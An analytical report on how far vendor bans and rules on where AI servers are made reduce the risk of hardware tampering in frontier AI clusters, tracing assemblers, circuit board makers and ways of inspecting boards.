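# Untrusted-vendor bans and the concentration of AI server assembly: how much they reduce tampering risk

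## What vendor bans and location rules are meant to prevent

An untrusted-vendor ban keeps one company's equipment out of a country's networks, or a single buyer's, because a hostile state might direct or use that company. The best-known targets are Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In March 2021 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put both firms on its Covered List, a register of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Radio and network devices need FCC approval before they go on sale, and since 2022 the agency has refused to approve new models from either firm. A newer kind of rule excludes equipment from a given place, whoever makes it.

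These rules developed around phone networks, surveillance cameras and home routers. They now matter for AI because of how the industry buys its computers. A frontier cluster is the linked servers, network and supporting plant that a developer uses to train or run the most capable AI models. A few Taiwanese contract manufacturers, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most of the servers, which other companies then sell or use under their own names. These manufacturers have factories and suppliers in China, and none of the three is on the Covered List. Someone therefore has to decide which companies' equipment may go into a cluster and where it may be made, which is hard to do well without knowing what the decision is meant to prevent.

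### What a frontier cluster contains

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes one recent rack, the GB300 NVL72, in its design guide *System Hardware & Components*. The rack holds 72 GPUs (the chips that do the heavy arithmetic) and 36 general-purpose processors, spread over 18 compute trays. Nine more trays contain switches that connect every GPU to every other. Each compute tray also has solid-state drives, network adapters, and a card with its own processor that controls traffic in and out of the server.

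A management controller is a small computer on a server board that can remotely switch the server on, reset it and update its firmware, the low-level software stored in a device. Whoever controls one is working below the operating system. The compute tray and the traffic card each have one. In a closely related NVIDIA system, the switch trays and power shelves have them too, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The controllers sit on a separate network, which takes 71 copper cables per rack.

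The number of parts grows quickly once racks are joined together. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists the parts needed for eight racks. Its rows for optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, add up to about 3,600, or roughly six for every GPU. A frontier cluster has hundreds or thousands of racks.

One rack can draw 142 kilowatts, so it needs substantial power and cooling equipment. Lenovo Press lists a coolant distribution unit, a manifold, quick disconnects and cold plates for Lenovo's version of the rack. Transformers, backup power and chillers sit outside the server hall, along with the building controls that run the ventilation, doors and fire systems. The companies that sell the servers rarely supply this equipment, so a buyer who checks only the servers misses it.

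### What an attacker could want from it

The most obvious thing to steal is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Training data, customers' data and the developer's research insights are also worth stealing. RAND researchers consider the insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread over so many people and places.

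Other attackers would rather do damage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs, which would leave the developer with a worse or subtly corrupted model. An attacker could also wait and shut the cluster down at a critical moment, such as during a military crisis.

Theft and sabotage require access to different equipment. A thief needs a part that handles the data and a way to get the data out. A saboteur may need neither. A power shelf doesn't handle model weights, but if it can be made to fail on command, it can stop the rack.Guarding only the chips that process the model is therefore not enough, because the equipment around them can also be used for sabotage.

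As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Thefts may still have happened, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce one. The same report cites research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority. Their ranking shows how worried informed people are, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of an attack, especially one through hardware.

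Attackers could also steal an AI company's model weights without tampering with its hardware, for example by using a stolen password. A 2024 RAND report found 38 distinct attack vectors against model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists supply chain attacks alongside wiretaps and armed break-ins.

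### Four routes to compromised hardware

Tampering is a deliberate, hidden change to hardware or its firmware, made before or during delivery or through an update, to steal data or cause failure. Someone can turn equipment against its owner by four routes: through the vendor, the factory, the shipment, or remotely over a network. It helps to consider each route separately because a measure that blocks one can leave another unprotected.

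Vendor bans are meant to guard against a company that helps its government tamper with its products, which it may do willingly or because the law requires it. For example, a maker of management controllers could sell honest products for five years and then, at a ministry's request, send one customer a malicious update. Because the vendor holds the signing key, the update would carry a genuine signature and pass the customer's checks. In a July order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC worries about a slower version, in which logic hidden in a chip lies dormant for years before something triggers it. There are also grounds to suspect real vendors of cooperating. Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, recounts the case of Kaspersky, the Russian security-software company. US intelligence reported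 in 2023 that former Russian intelligence officers on its staff were still sharing client data with serving officers.

Tampering by the factory route requires only a disloyal employee or an intruder, even if the company itself is loyal. For example, a technician at a trusted firm's plant could load altered firmware onto the boards bound for one AI developer without head office knowing. Chris McGuire, whose comments the FCC quotes with approval in the July order, says, "A single actor anywhere in the design or fabrication chain can introduce the defect." This is a good argument for worrying about chips, but it fits poorly with the rule it supports. The rule excludes digital parts from companies on the Covered List, and the technician's employer is not on that list.

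Someone can also tamper with equipment after it leaves the factory. Servers pass through warehouses, airports and customs sheds, and an attacker could divert a pallet overnight, open one machine, swap a part and reseal the carton. The country of manufacture matters little to this risk except as it changes the route, since even a server built in Texas for a buyer in Ohio has to be shipped there.

Finally, an attacker can break in remotely by exploiting a flaw in an ordinary product or hijacking the system its maker uses to send updates. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign, took over old routers whose makers had stopped fixing security flaws. Security Point Break (2026), citing the US Justice Department, reports that most were from Cisco and Netgear, both American companies. The standard example of a hijacked update system is that of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management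 software. Russian intelligence broke into the company's systems and inserted malicious code into updates that went to many organizations, including several US government departments.

Exploiting an accidental flaw in a router is not strictly tampering, since nobody altered the router before its owner plugged it in. But an intruder who gets in that way may be able to plant altered firmware, which leaves the owner no better off than if the router had come from the factory with it.

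### Who made it, and where

Producer-based restrictions exclude equipment made by particular companies. The Covered List entries for Huawei and ZTE, for example, apply wherever those companies manufacture it. Location-based restrictions exclude equipment made in particular places, regardless of the manufacturer. The FCC added its first such entry, for foreign-made drones, in December 2025, and added one for routers in March 2026.

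The router entry shows how a location rule differs from a vendor ban. It covers routers from every foreign country, including friendly ones, whatever the maker's nationality. Netgear and Amazon, both American companies, had to obtain exemptions for some of their routers in April. The FCC also counts design and development as stages of production, so the rule even covers a router that a foreign company designs and then builds in the United States, as the law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* points out.

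Suppose a Chinese company assembles a server in Mexico and a Taiwanese company assembles another in China. A ban on the Chinese company would block only the first server, and a ban on goods assembled in China would block only the second. A buyer worried about both servers needs both rules, or one rule that covers both cases.

Some rules are hard to classify as either producer-based or location-based. The US Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) cover suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls, or has under its jurisdiction or direction. The department's list of adversaries is China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This is a producer-based test, since it depends on whom the company answers to. But a Taiwanese firm's subsidiary in Shenzhen also operates under Chinese law, so a test of jurisdiction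 can depend on geography too.

### Three motives for the same rule

A government may exclude foreign equipment because it fears tampering. It may also fear supply denial, in which another country stops selling it something essential. Or it may want the factories for their jobs and know-how, which is industrial policy.

All three appear in the FCC (2026) notice announcing the router rule. The attached national security finding warns of "potential built-in backdoors" and says the United States can no longer depend on foreign nations for router manufacturing, which is a supply concern. A company that wants an exemption must submit a "detailed, time-bound plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States" and report its progress every quarter.

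The Internet Governance Project's *Fake Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the rule is industrial policy in disguise. The article wrongly describes the rule as a ban on goods from adversary countries only, but its main argument doesn't depend on that. It argues that investigators of the Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon campaigns never identified a backdoor installed at the factory. The hackers used unpatched flaws, default passwords and exposed management pages, and they favoured old devices. A ban on new models leaves old devices in place, and if it also raises prices, people will keep them longer.

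I think this is right about those attacks, as far as the public evidence goes, but it doesn't rule out tampering. Hardware-level changes are exceptionally hard to find, as the FCC notes in the July order, and ordinary security software isn't built to look for them. A state with a working backdoor would also be foolish to risk exposing it on home routers it could break into with the password "admin". So the campaigns do little to support a ban on foreign factories or to show that no factory has ever planted anything.

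A measure can serve one motive very well and do almost nothing for another. If a company moves its router production from Vietnam to Texas but keeps the same firmware, America gains a factory, but the routers are just as vulnerable to remote attack. The move might slightly reduce the risk of tampering at the factory if American plants are easier to inspect. A ban on Huawei deals with one vendor that might tamper, but it doesn't bring production home, and it can leave buyers more dependent on the remaining suppliers. Stockpiling spare transformers is a sensible precaution against being cut off, but it doesn't protect against tampering, because the spares could be compromised too.

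The risk of tampering and the risk of a supply cutoff differ most for simple parts. The FCC's July order covers only logic-bearing components, roughly those that process digital signals, and leaves out brackets, housings, plain connectors and similar parts. That makes sense if the fear is tampering, because a metal bracket cannot run hidden code, but a lack of brackets could still stop a cluster from being built. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describing a 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that many critical data center components come mostly or only from China. Some of those parts could be used for sabotage, while others could only be withheld to delay construction. A buyer should know which problem a part poses before paying extra to avoid it.

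### The question, and the order of the work

The router rule barely affects frontier clusters because it covers only consumer-grade devices meant mainly for homes. But anyone choosing equipment for a cluster faces the same questions about which vendors and manufacturing locations to allow, and how much excluding the rest reduces the risk of tampering.

To answer it, the buyer first traces suppliers, from the company that assembles the server down to the makers of its circuit boards and small components. The buyer can then judge each vendor by its home country's law and by its record, and check the purchase against the bans already in force. The next step is to check the optical modules, power, cooling, cameras and building controls, which are easy to forget, and any suspect equipment already installed. Before writing supply requirements into contracts, the buyer needs to allow for the possibility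 that China will retaliate against restrictions. There is reason to start early, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. The last step is to estimate how much the risk has fallen, which depends on all the earlier steps. The estimate should include a comparison with spending the same money on assurance, meaning inspection, testing and cryptographic checks that a product is what it should be, whoever made it.

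## Finding out who assembles an AI server, and where

The brand on an AI rack doesn't reliably show who built it. An American company may sell a rack whose trays Quanta assembled in Mexico around boards that Wistron made in Taiwan. A buyer who wants to know who had a chance to tamper with a server therefore has to trace it through each factory.

### One rack, from bare board to cluster

Manufacturers number the stages of server assembly from L1 to L12. The four that matter most here are L6 (the board), L10 (the complete server), L11 (the rack) and L12 (the cluster). Sources define the labels differently. *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a guide from the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE, defines L6 as a chassis with a motherboard, power supply and cooling, but not necessarily processors. Analysts of NVIDIA's racks use L6 for a circuit board with its chips attached. A buyer who asks a supplier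 who did L6 should specify which work they mean.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds the GB300 rack and has the same number of GPUs and general-purpose processors. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe who builds it. The rack starts as bare circuit boards from specialist makers, some of them Chinese. At L6, machines solder the chips onto the boards. Each main board holds two GPUs and one general-purpose processor. Wistron and Foxconn are the main suppliers of these boards.

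Most of this work has been done in Taiwan. In mid-2025, more than 90% of NVIDIA's GPU modules and boards came from Taiwan, according to a Nikkei Asia investigation summarised in Evertiq's *Trump's first onshoring win isn’t the iPhone*. The share may have fallen since, because Foxconn has been preparing to make boards in Houston and Guadalajara, Mexico. But NVIDIA still describes more than a million Vera Rubin rack components from 25 factory sites coming together in Taiwan.

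Someone at an L6 plant can add or swap a chip, and the new design makes such a change harder to spot later. Right after soldering, the plant now attaches a cold plate that covers the whole main board. On earlier racks, this happened at L10. Anyone who wants to inspect the board after it leaves the plant has to remove the plate, and few buyers will do that for thousands of trays.

At L10 the boards go into a compute tray. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says this takes five minutes, down from two hours on the previous generation, because the new tray has no internal cables. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for it. Smaller companies get their trays from those three or assemble them without automation. NVIDIA may also start selling finished trays, according to an unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*.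 That might not change much about who assembles them. TrendForce (2025) noted that Wistron, responding to similar reports, said it was still handling the work.

L10 is also where the server first runs as a complete machine. Depending on the order, staff set up the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), the management controller's firmware, the drivers and the operating system, and then test everything under load. This work gives them a legitimate reason to write to the same chips an attacker would want to change.

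The most sensitive parts of the tray also vary by customer. Chu and colleagues report that hyperscalers usually design their own management modules. The researchers also expect most hyperscalers to replace NVIDIA's traffic card with their own. The makers of those modules may not appear on any list of NVIDIA's partners. A smaller developer is more likely to use NVIDIA's standard card, which has a management chip from Aspeed, a Taiwanese chip designer.

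At L11, many companies in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly the United States install the trays, switches, power equipment and cooling pipes in a rack. Staff set up the management network and bring the devices to matching firmware versions, so one malicious file could reach the whole rack. At L12, they connect the racks and install software across the cluster. They may do much of this in a factory, but they make the last connections at the data center. The installers there can reach every rack, but the buyer can vet them and watch them work.

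### How much each company builds

Foxconn has roughly 40% of the AI server market, according to *Taiwan AI Servers* (Brown, 2026). Its chairman, Young Liu, said in October that the company had met its 40% goal and wanted 45% as early as 2027. Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026) reports that he hopes to reach half within a couple of years. These are Foxconn's own claims, and a share of racks can differ a good deal from a share of revenue.

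Comparable shares for the other assemblers are hard to find, but total revenues give a rough idea of size. In the first quarter of 2026 Foxconn took in about $66.6 billion, Wistron $26.5 billion, Quanta $25.3 billion, Wiwynn $8.7 billion and Inventec $6.3 billion. These totals include other products, such as the iPhones Foxconn assembles. Wiwynn is a Wistron subsidiary, so a buyer who splits an order between them still depends on one group.

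Who assembles a server also depends on the type of chip in it. Foxconn leads in NVIDIA racks, while Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on servers built around the hyperscalers' own chips, according to TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026). A developer that trains on Google's or Amazon's chips may therefore depend on different factories from one that trains on NVIDIA's.

Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter*, found that contract manufacturers' direct sales grew by 2% in a year but fell from 64.1% of server revenue to 50.2%. Their share fell because other sellers grew faster, above all Dell, whose server revenue more than tripled. The data cover all servers and record who sold them, so they are weak evidence of who built AI servers.

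Mainland Chinese companies have a smaller share of this market. Lenovo had 4.6% of server revenue and IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, had 3.3%. Brown, of the engineering site Electronics360, lists Lenovo and Aivres, an Inspur affiliate, among the companies building Vera Rubin systems.

Foxconn runs much of its server and network-equipment business through a mainland subsidiary, Foxconn Industrial Internet, which listed in Shanghai in 2018. Foxconn's Taiwanese parent, Hon Hai, owns most of the subsidiary's shares, but the subsidiary is a Chinese company and must obey Chinese law, so the US Commerce Department's ICTS rules would plausibly cover it.

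A buyer who has approved "Foxconn" therefore still needs to know which legal entity signs the contract, owns the plant, employs the assembly workers and holds the firmware signing keys. These details could differ between two racks from the same group.

### Where the finished servers come from

In the first five months of 2026, the United States imported $53.5 billion of servers from Taiwan and $46.9 billion from Mexico. Marginal Revolution's *Mexico (Taiwan) fact of the day* (2026) reproduces these Financial Times figures, and El Cronista's *El nuevo motor mexicano* gives the period they cover. Mexico's share was 40%, which implies a total of about $117 billion and a Taiwanese share of about 46%. Mexico moved ahead of Taiwan in May, and Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Mexico led for the second quarter as a whole.

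Other published figures look inconsistent with these, mostly because they count different goods. *México se consolida como centro estratégico para ensamblar servidores de IA* (Medrano, 2026) uses a narrow customs code for processing units. El Cronista's *El 'efecto Taiwán'* (2026) gives shares for computer equipment from the Mexican bank Banamex. Expansión's *La carrera por la IA 'enriquece' a México* (2026) gives two broader sets of figures from an American manufacturers' group.

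| US imports of | Period | Taiwan | Mexico | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Jan–May 2026 | $53.5bn | $46.9bn | | Marginal Revolution |
| Processing units (code 847150) | Jan–Mar 2026 | 50.6% | 37.2% | Thailand 8.7% | Medrano |
| Computer equipment | Jan–Jun 2026 | 36% | 34.5% | China 2.0% | El Cronista |
| Data-processing machines, laptops included | 2025 | $86.4bn | $89.9bn | Vietnam $34.4bn | Expansión |
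| Nine kinds of data center equipment | 2025 | $159bn | $142bn | Vietnam $86bn | Expansión |

None of these categories contains only AI servers. Some sources also give a total of $165 billion for 2025, with $86 billion from Taiwan and about $80 billion from Mexico. That total is suspect because it leaves nothing for Thailand or Vietnam and gives Mexico nearly half, when the usual claim is 40%. The $86 billion probably comes from the broader category that includes laptops.

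China directly supplied 60.4% of American computer imports in 2017 and 2.0% in the first half of 2026. Across the nine kinds of data center equipment, its share fell from 41% in 2020 to 11% in 2025. Neither figure includes the Chinese parts inside a server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico.

Many of the new plants are close to the US border. Kelly lists them in *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Foxconn put $241 million into AI server production in the Mexican state of Chihuahua. Inventec, Pegatron and Wiwynn have opened or expanded plants in Ciudad Juárez, across the river from El Paso, and Quanta has expanded in Monterrey. In 2025 Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron announced plans to build AI servers in Texas, where the last three would open their first American factories. Kelly cautions that announced investments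 don't always reach the promised size or arrive on time.

Buyers who would rather avoid Taiwanese-owned assemblers have some alternatives in Mexico. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) lists Flex, Jabil and Sanmina among the companies expanding there.

### What the hyperscalers ask for

Tariffs explain much of the move. By April 2025 American duties on Chinese servers and computer equipment had passed 100%. The largest customers were also pressing their suppliers to leave China. Microsoft wanted at least 80% of its server parts to come from elsewhere, according to a Nikkei report that BIN.ua's *Microsoft хоче виробляти більшість продуктів поза Китаєм з 2026 року* summarised in October 2025. Google urged its suppliers to expand server production in Thailand, where one of them built four plants. The Nikkei report relies on unnamed people in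 the supply chain.

The same people doubted that Microsoft could get what it wanted quickly. One supplier's executive said moving assembly was fairly easy, but moving component production was drastic and very difficult. Amazon considered cutting its orders from Shennan Circuits, a Chinese circuit board maker according to PurePC's *Microsoft przenosi produkcję poza Chiny*. A source said Chinese suppliers were good, long-standing partners and hard to replace.

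An 80% target also leaves room for tampering. A GPU server system has about 1.2 million chips and other components, according to Evertiq. If Microsoft counts by number, a system could meet the target with 240,000 parts from China, and one of those could be the memory chip that holds the management controller's firmware. A short list of parts that may never come from China would protect the buyer better than a percentage.

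These companies have publicly argued against tougher rules. When the FCC began work on a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers, Microsoft lobbied to stop it, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft presses Trump admin to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). Amazon, Google and Meta also objected, but AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reports that the administration planned to go ahead. A company can set its own target for avoiding Chinese parts and still oppose a federal ban, because it can relax the target, but not the ban, when it can't find a substitute. Because companies can relax them, private targets are weak evidence that any particular server is free of Chinese parts.

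### What moving a factory changes

Suppose a Taiwanese company moves its tray assembly from Shenzhen to Ciudad Juárez but keeps the same boards, firmware, senior engineers and owners. Customs records would then list the server as Mexican, but much of the tampering risk would remain.

Production lines in Juárez still assemble parts shipped from Asia, according to the Financial Times, quoted in IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). UBS estimates that more than 95% of the inputs to computers and other electronics assembled in Mexico are imported (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico in Numbers*). Mexico also imports servers from Taiwan, worth $28.4 billion according to S&P Global (2026). A chip hidden on a board at L6 would arrive in Juárez with the board, and the new plant would build it into a tray.

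Moving assembly to Mexico helps against tampering on the assembly line. Chinese security officers can't walk into a plant in Juárez, and they have far less power over a Mexican technician than over one whose family lives in Shenzhen. They could still bribe someone or send an agent to apply for a job, but they would have to do it in a foreign country.

Finished racks, which can weigh more than two tonnes, now enter Texas by truck instead of crossing the Pacific. But the boards still cross the Pacific, and they pass through an extra set of warehouses on the way.

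Moving assembly to a new plant leaves remote attacks as easy as before, because the firmware is the same. The new plant also needs a connection to the company's systems, which gives hackers another way in. Being in Mexico doesn't keep them out, since a ransomware gang broke into a Foxconn plant in Ciudad Juárez in 2020.

Moving final assembly to Texas brings it under American law, but may not change where the boards come from, since Kelly expects the Mexican plants to supply the Texan ones. Relocation helps most when the board work moves too, or when the buyer uses the shorter distance to put inspectors in the plant. Otherwise, it mainly reduces the risk from people on the final assembly line.

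### Beijing's leverage, and intruders

Relocating server assembly also leaves the owner's other factories in place. Taiwanese companies sent about 85% of their foreign investment to China in 2010 and less than 10% in 2024–25, but they still have significant production there, according to Kelly. Foxconn assembles most of Apple's iPhones in China (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). Beijing can therefore threaten a business that is very important to Foxconn without interfering with its AI server production.

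Beijing has shown that it can put pressure on Foxconn. In October 2023, Chinese authorities opened tax audits and land-use inspections at several Foxconn sites while the company's founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan. Beijing called the checks normal. Gou withdrew the following month. Whatever the motive, officials who can audit a factory can also delay its permits or exports.

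Asking a company to tamper with its products is a much bigger demand. Foxconn earned 54% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from its cloud and networking division, and a single proven case of sabotage could destroy that business. Its managers would have strong reasons to refuse, or to move production out of reach. A Chinese intelligence service would probably find it easier to recruit one engineer or hack the company than to coerce its board. If so, how well the company controls its staff and computers should concern a buyer more than its loyalty.

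Hackers have broken into Taiwanese technology companies repeatedly. In 2018 intruders hijacked the update system of ASUS, a computer maker that now also builds AI servers, and sent malicious updates with genuine ASUS signatures to many thousands of PCs. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it believed were Chinese had targeted at least seven of the island's chip companies, seeking source code and chip designs. A ransomware gang stole Apple product designs from Quanta in 2021.

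None of these intruders is known to have altered an AI server on its way to a customer. The closest case is the ASUS attack, which resembled the one on SolarWinds.

### One supplier or four

A buyer who can't be sure of any assembler may want to split the order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each assembler has a 1% chance of being compromised. With one supplier, the whole cluster has a 1% chance of being affected. With four independent suppliers that each build a quarter of the cluster, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, but usually only a quarter of the cluster is then affected.

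The expected share of bad servers is 1% in both cases. Splitting the order makes it more likely that some servers are bad, but it cuts the chance that at least half the cluster is affected from 1% to about 0.06%.

That trade-off is worthwhile against an attacker who wants to shut the cluster down, since three-quarters of the machines would usually survive, but not against theft if one compromised server is enough to steal the model. A single server may hold only part of a large model's weights, but an intruder who controls it can try to reach the others. Splitting may also not help against subtle sabotage of a training run, because the servers continually combine their results during training and bad numbers from one can affect the whole model.

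The suppliers are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Four assemblers may all use main boards from the same Wistron plant, or management chips from Aspeed. If that shared source has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of losing the whole cluster is back to about 1%, however many companies assemble the trays. A buyer should check that the suppliers differ at L6 before paying extra for several at L10.

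One argument for using few factories is that they are easier to guard. A buyer with one assembler can spend its whole inspection budget there, station people in the plant and test more of its output. Four suppliers would each need a theft risk of about 0.25% to match the overall risk of one supplier at 1%. According to NVIDIA, Foxconn already uses cameras and vision software to check how workers carry out assembly procedures. Foxconn does this to improve manufacturing, but a buyer could ask for the records to supervise assembly more closely.

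But a big factory is also a better target. An agent inside a company with 40% of the market might reach several AI developers at once, which would justify far more effort than an attack on a small assembler. Extra security has to more than offset that extra effort. That security also requires access to the factory, which a large customer can probably negotiate but a small one may not get.

A developer whose main fear is theft could keep the model's weights on racks from one closely inspected assembler and use a second assembler's racks for less sensitive work. The two groups of racks would need separate networks, or an attacker could still reach the weights through a compromised server on the less sensitive side. If the main fear is a shutdown during a crisis, the developer has more reason to split the important racks between assemblers, provided their boards and firmware come from different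 places.

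## Tracing circuit boards and small components beneath the assembler

A buyer who has identified the L6 plant knows who soldered the chips to the board, but not who made the board or the thousands of tiny parts around the chips. Checking the makers of all these parts could cost more than it is worth. How many of them to check depends on how someone could tamper with a board or a capacitor, which depends on how manufacturers make them.

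### How a server board is made

A bare circuit board is a stack of copper wiring and insulation. The maker starts with laminate, which is glass cloth set in resin with copper foil on both faces. It prints the wiring pattern onto the copper and etches the rest away, leaving thin copper lines called traces. It then uses a camera to check each layer against the design, because the inner layers are hard to see once the layers are stacked.

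The maker stacks the etched sheets with uncured resin between them and presses them under heat into one solid panel. It then drills holes through the panel and lines them with copper in a chemical bath so that current can pass between layers. For the densest boards, the maker repeats these steps several times, adding new layers on each side of a finished core. Finally, it etches the outer layers, adds a protective coating, and uses probes to check that the board has every connection in the design and no others.

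Boards with 22 or more layers go mainly into AI servers, fast switches and similar equipment. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reports that the layers have to line up to within micrometres and that thick boards tend to clog and break drill bits. Relatively few factories can do this work, which limits a buyer's choice.

The L6 plant later solders on the chips and the passive components. Passive components respond to electricity in a fixed way and can't process anything. Capacitors store a small charge next to a chip and release it when the chip suddenly needs more current. Resistors limit current or hold a signal line at a set voltage.

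### Who makes the boards and capacitors

Chinese-owned factories made about 36% of the world's circuit boards by value in 2025, according to the market researcher Prismark, as cited in Huxiu's *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Factories located in mainland China, whoever owns them, make over half of world output, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Printed Circuit Boards Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*. MarketPublishers sells market reports and is a weaker source, but if both figures are roughly right, foreign-owned factories in China make at least a seventh of the world's boards.

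The United States has about 4% of the circuit board market, down from about 30% three decades ago, according to the Printed Circuit Board Association of America, which lobbies for American makers.

Chinese companies are especially strong in the boards that AI servers need. A draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filing site, leaves out the applicant's name, but the description fits WUS Printed Circuit, based in Jiangsu province. The applicant claims 10.2% of the market for data center boards in 2025 and 14.9% of the market for boards with at least 22 layers, and ranks itself first in both. Two other mainland companies are among the top five makers of those high-layer boards, which brings the Chinese share to at least 39%. An American company has 12.2% and a Taiwanese one 10.9%.

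Victory Giant, based in Guangdong province, supplies NVIDIA, according to the South China Morning Post. In its prospectus on HKEXnews (2026), the company claims 13.8% of the market for AI and high-performance computing boards in the first half of 2025, up from 1.7% in 2024. Both suppliers paid the consultants who calculated their rankings, and they define their markets differently, so their shares aren't comparable.

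The owner's nationality and the factory's location often differ. Victory Giant has plants in Thailand and Malaysia as well as three in mainland China. Huxiu reports that TTM, a large American board maker, is expanding in China. Shengyi Technology, a Chinese company, supplies laminate for AI servers, so a board from a Taiwanese factory could be made with Chinese laminate.

Chinese companies have a smaller role in capacitors. The leading makers of the ceramic capacitors on server boards include Murata, TDK and Taiyo Yuden of Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. All four have factories in China. The main Chinese-owned makers, such as Fenghua and Chaozhou Three-Circle, are smaller, so a buyer could exclude Chinese companies without losing the leading suppliers. Excluding every capacitor made in China would be much harder, because it would rule out some of what Murata and Samsung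 Electro-Mechanics make.

### What someone could do to a board

A bare board normally holds no program, so someone who alters its traces can only add a connection, remove one or make one unreliable. Such a change could still disable a protection. For example, a trace might keep a firmware chip locked so that nobody can rewrite it. If the board maker cuts that trace, the lock no longer works, but an attacker still needs another way to reach the chip and write to it.

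An added part is more dangerous because it can be a chip with its own program. The management controller loads its firmware from a memory chip over a few traces, and a device on those traces could change the firmware as it loads. The easiest place to add one is the L6 plant. A board maker could also bury a chip between the layers. This is plausible, since the company that appears to be WUS says in its draft on HKEXnews that it mass-produces boards with embedded power semiconductors.

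The best-known allegation of this kind is unproven. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on boards for Supermicro, an American server company. Supermicro denied it, as did Apple and Amazon, which the report named as victims, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that such an attack was practical. He used about $200 of equipment to solder a small chip onto a Cisco firewall's board, and the chip gave him administrator access.

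Someone could also make the parts fail early. A board maker might plate the holes too thinly, so that they crack after months of heating and cooling, and a capacitor maker could use poor material that eventually short-circuits. In the early 2000s, capacitors that were faulty by accident failed in computers from many brands, and Dell alone set aside $300 million for repairs. But a saboteur can't choose when a weak capacitor fails, so it would be far less useful in a crisis than a chip that runs code, which can be triggered by a command.

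| Change | Who could make it | What it gives an attacker | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered trace | Board maker | Help for another attack | Electrical test or X-ray, compared with the buyer's own design |
| Chip buried in the board | Board maker | Power to read or change signals | Detailed X-ray scan |
| Part added on the surface | L6 plant, or anyone handling the board later | Power to read or change signals | Photograph or X-ray, before the cold plate goes on |
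| Thin plating or bad laminate | Board maker | Early failures at unpredictable times | Cutting up sample boards, heat testing |
| Weak capacitor | Capacitor maker | Early failures at unpredictable times | Testing samples under heat and high voltage |
| Altered logic inside a chip | Chip designer or maker | Code that can steal data or wait for a command | Very little that a buyer can do |

Board makers can also help an attacker without altering anything. Victory Giant says it works with customers from the start of a product's design, and any board maker needs detailed files to make the boards. A spy who copies those files learns where the firmware traces run and can plan a change for someone else to make at another plant.

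### What inspection can find, and what it costs

Most changes to a board are easier to find than changes inside a chip, because the buyer can compare the board with its design. The buyer needs to use its own copy of the design and a tester independent of the board maker. Otherwise, a dishonest maker can check its altered boards against an altered file.

Sampling works well when a problem affects many boards. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 main boards, enough for about 280 Vera Rubin racks, and X-rays 300 of them at random. The chance of picking at least one altered board is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, if someone has altered 1% of them, but only 3% if someone has altered a single board. Sampling therefore offers decent protection against weak plating across a whole batch, but not against a single implant meant to steal a model. To catch that implant, the buyer needs to check every board in the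 most sensitive servers.

Reliable prices for these checks are hard to find. In July, the US Defense Department asked companies what its own proposed testing scheme would cost them, which suggests it doesn't know either. If an X-ray scan costs $500, for example, scanning 300 of the 10,000 boards adds $15 per board, while scanning all of them adds $500 per board. Tests that destroy the board are best done before L6, when a sample has no expensive GPUs on it.

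### The Pentagon's ban on Chinese boards

From 1 January 2027, the U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* bars the Secretary of Defense from acquiring "covered" circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban applies to both bare boards and boards with parts on them. It covers boards that help route, connect, transmit or secure data in devices commonly connected to a network, though the Defense Department can add other products by rule.

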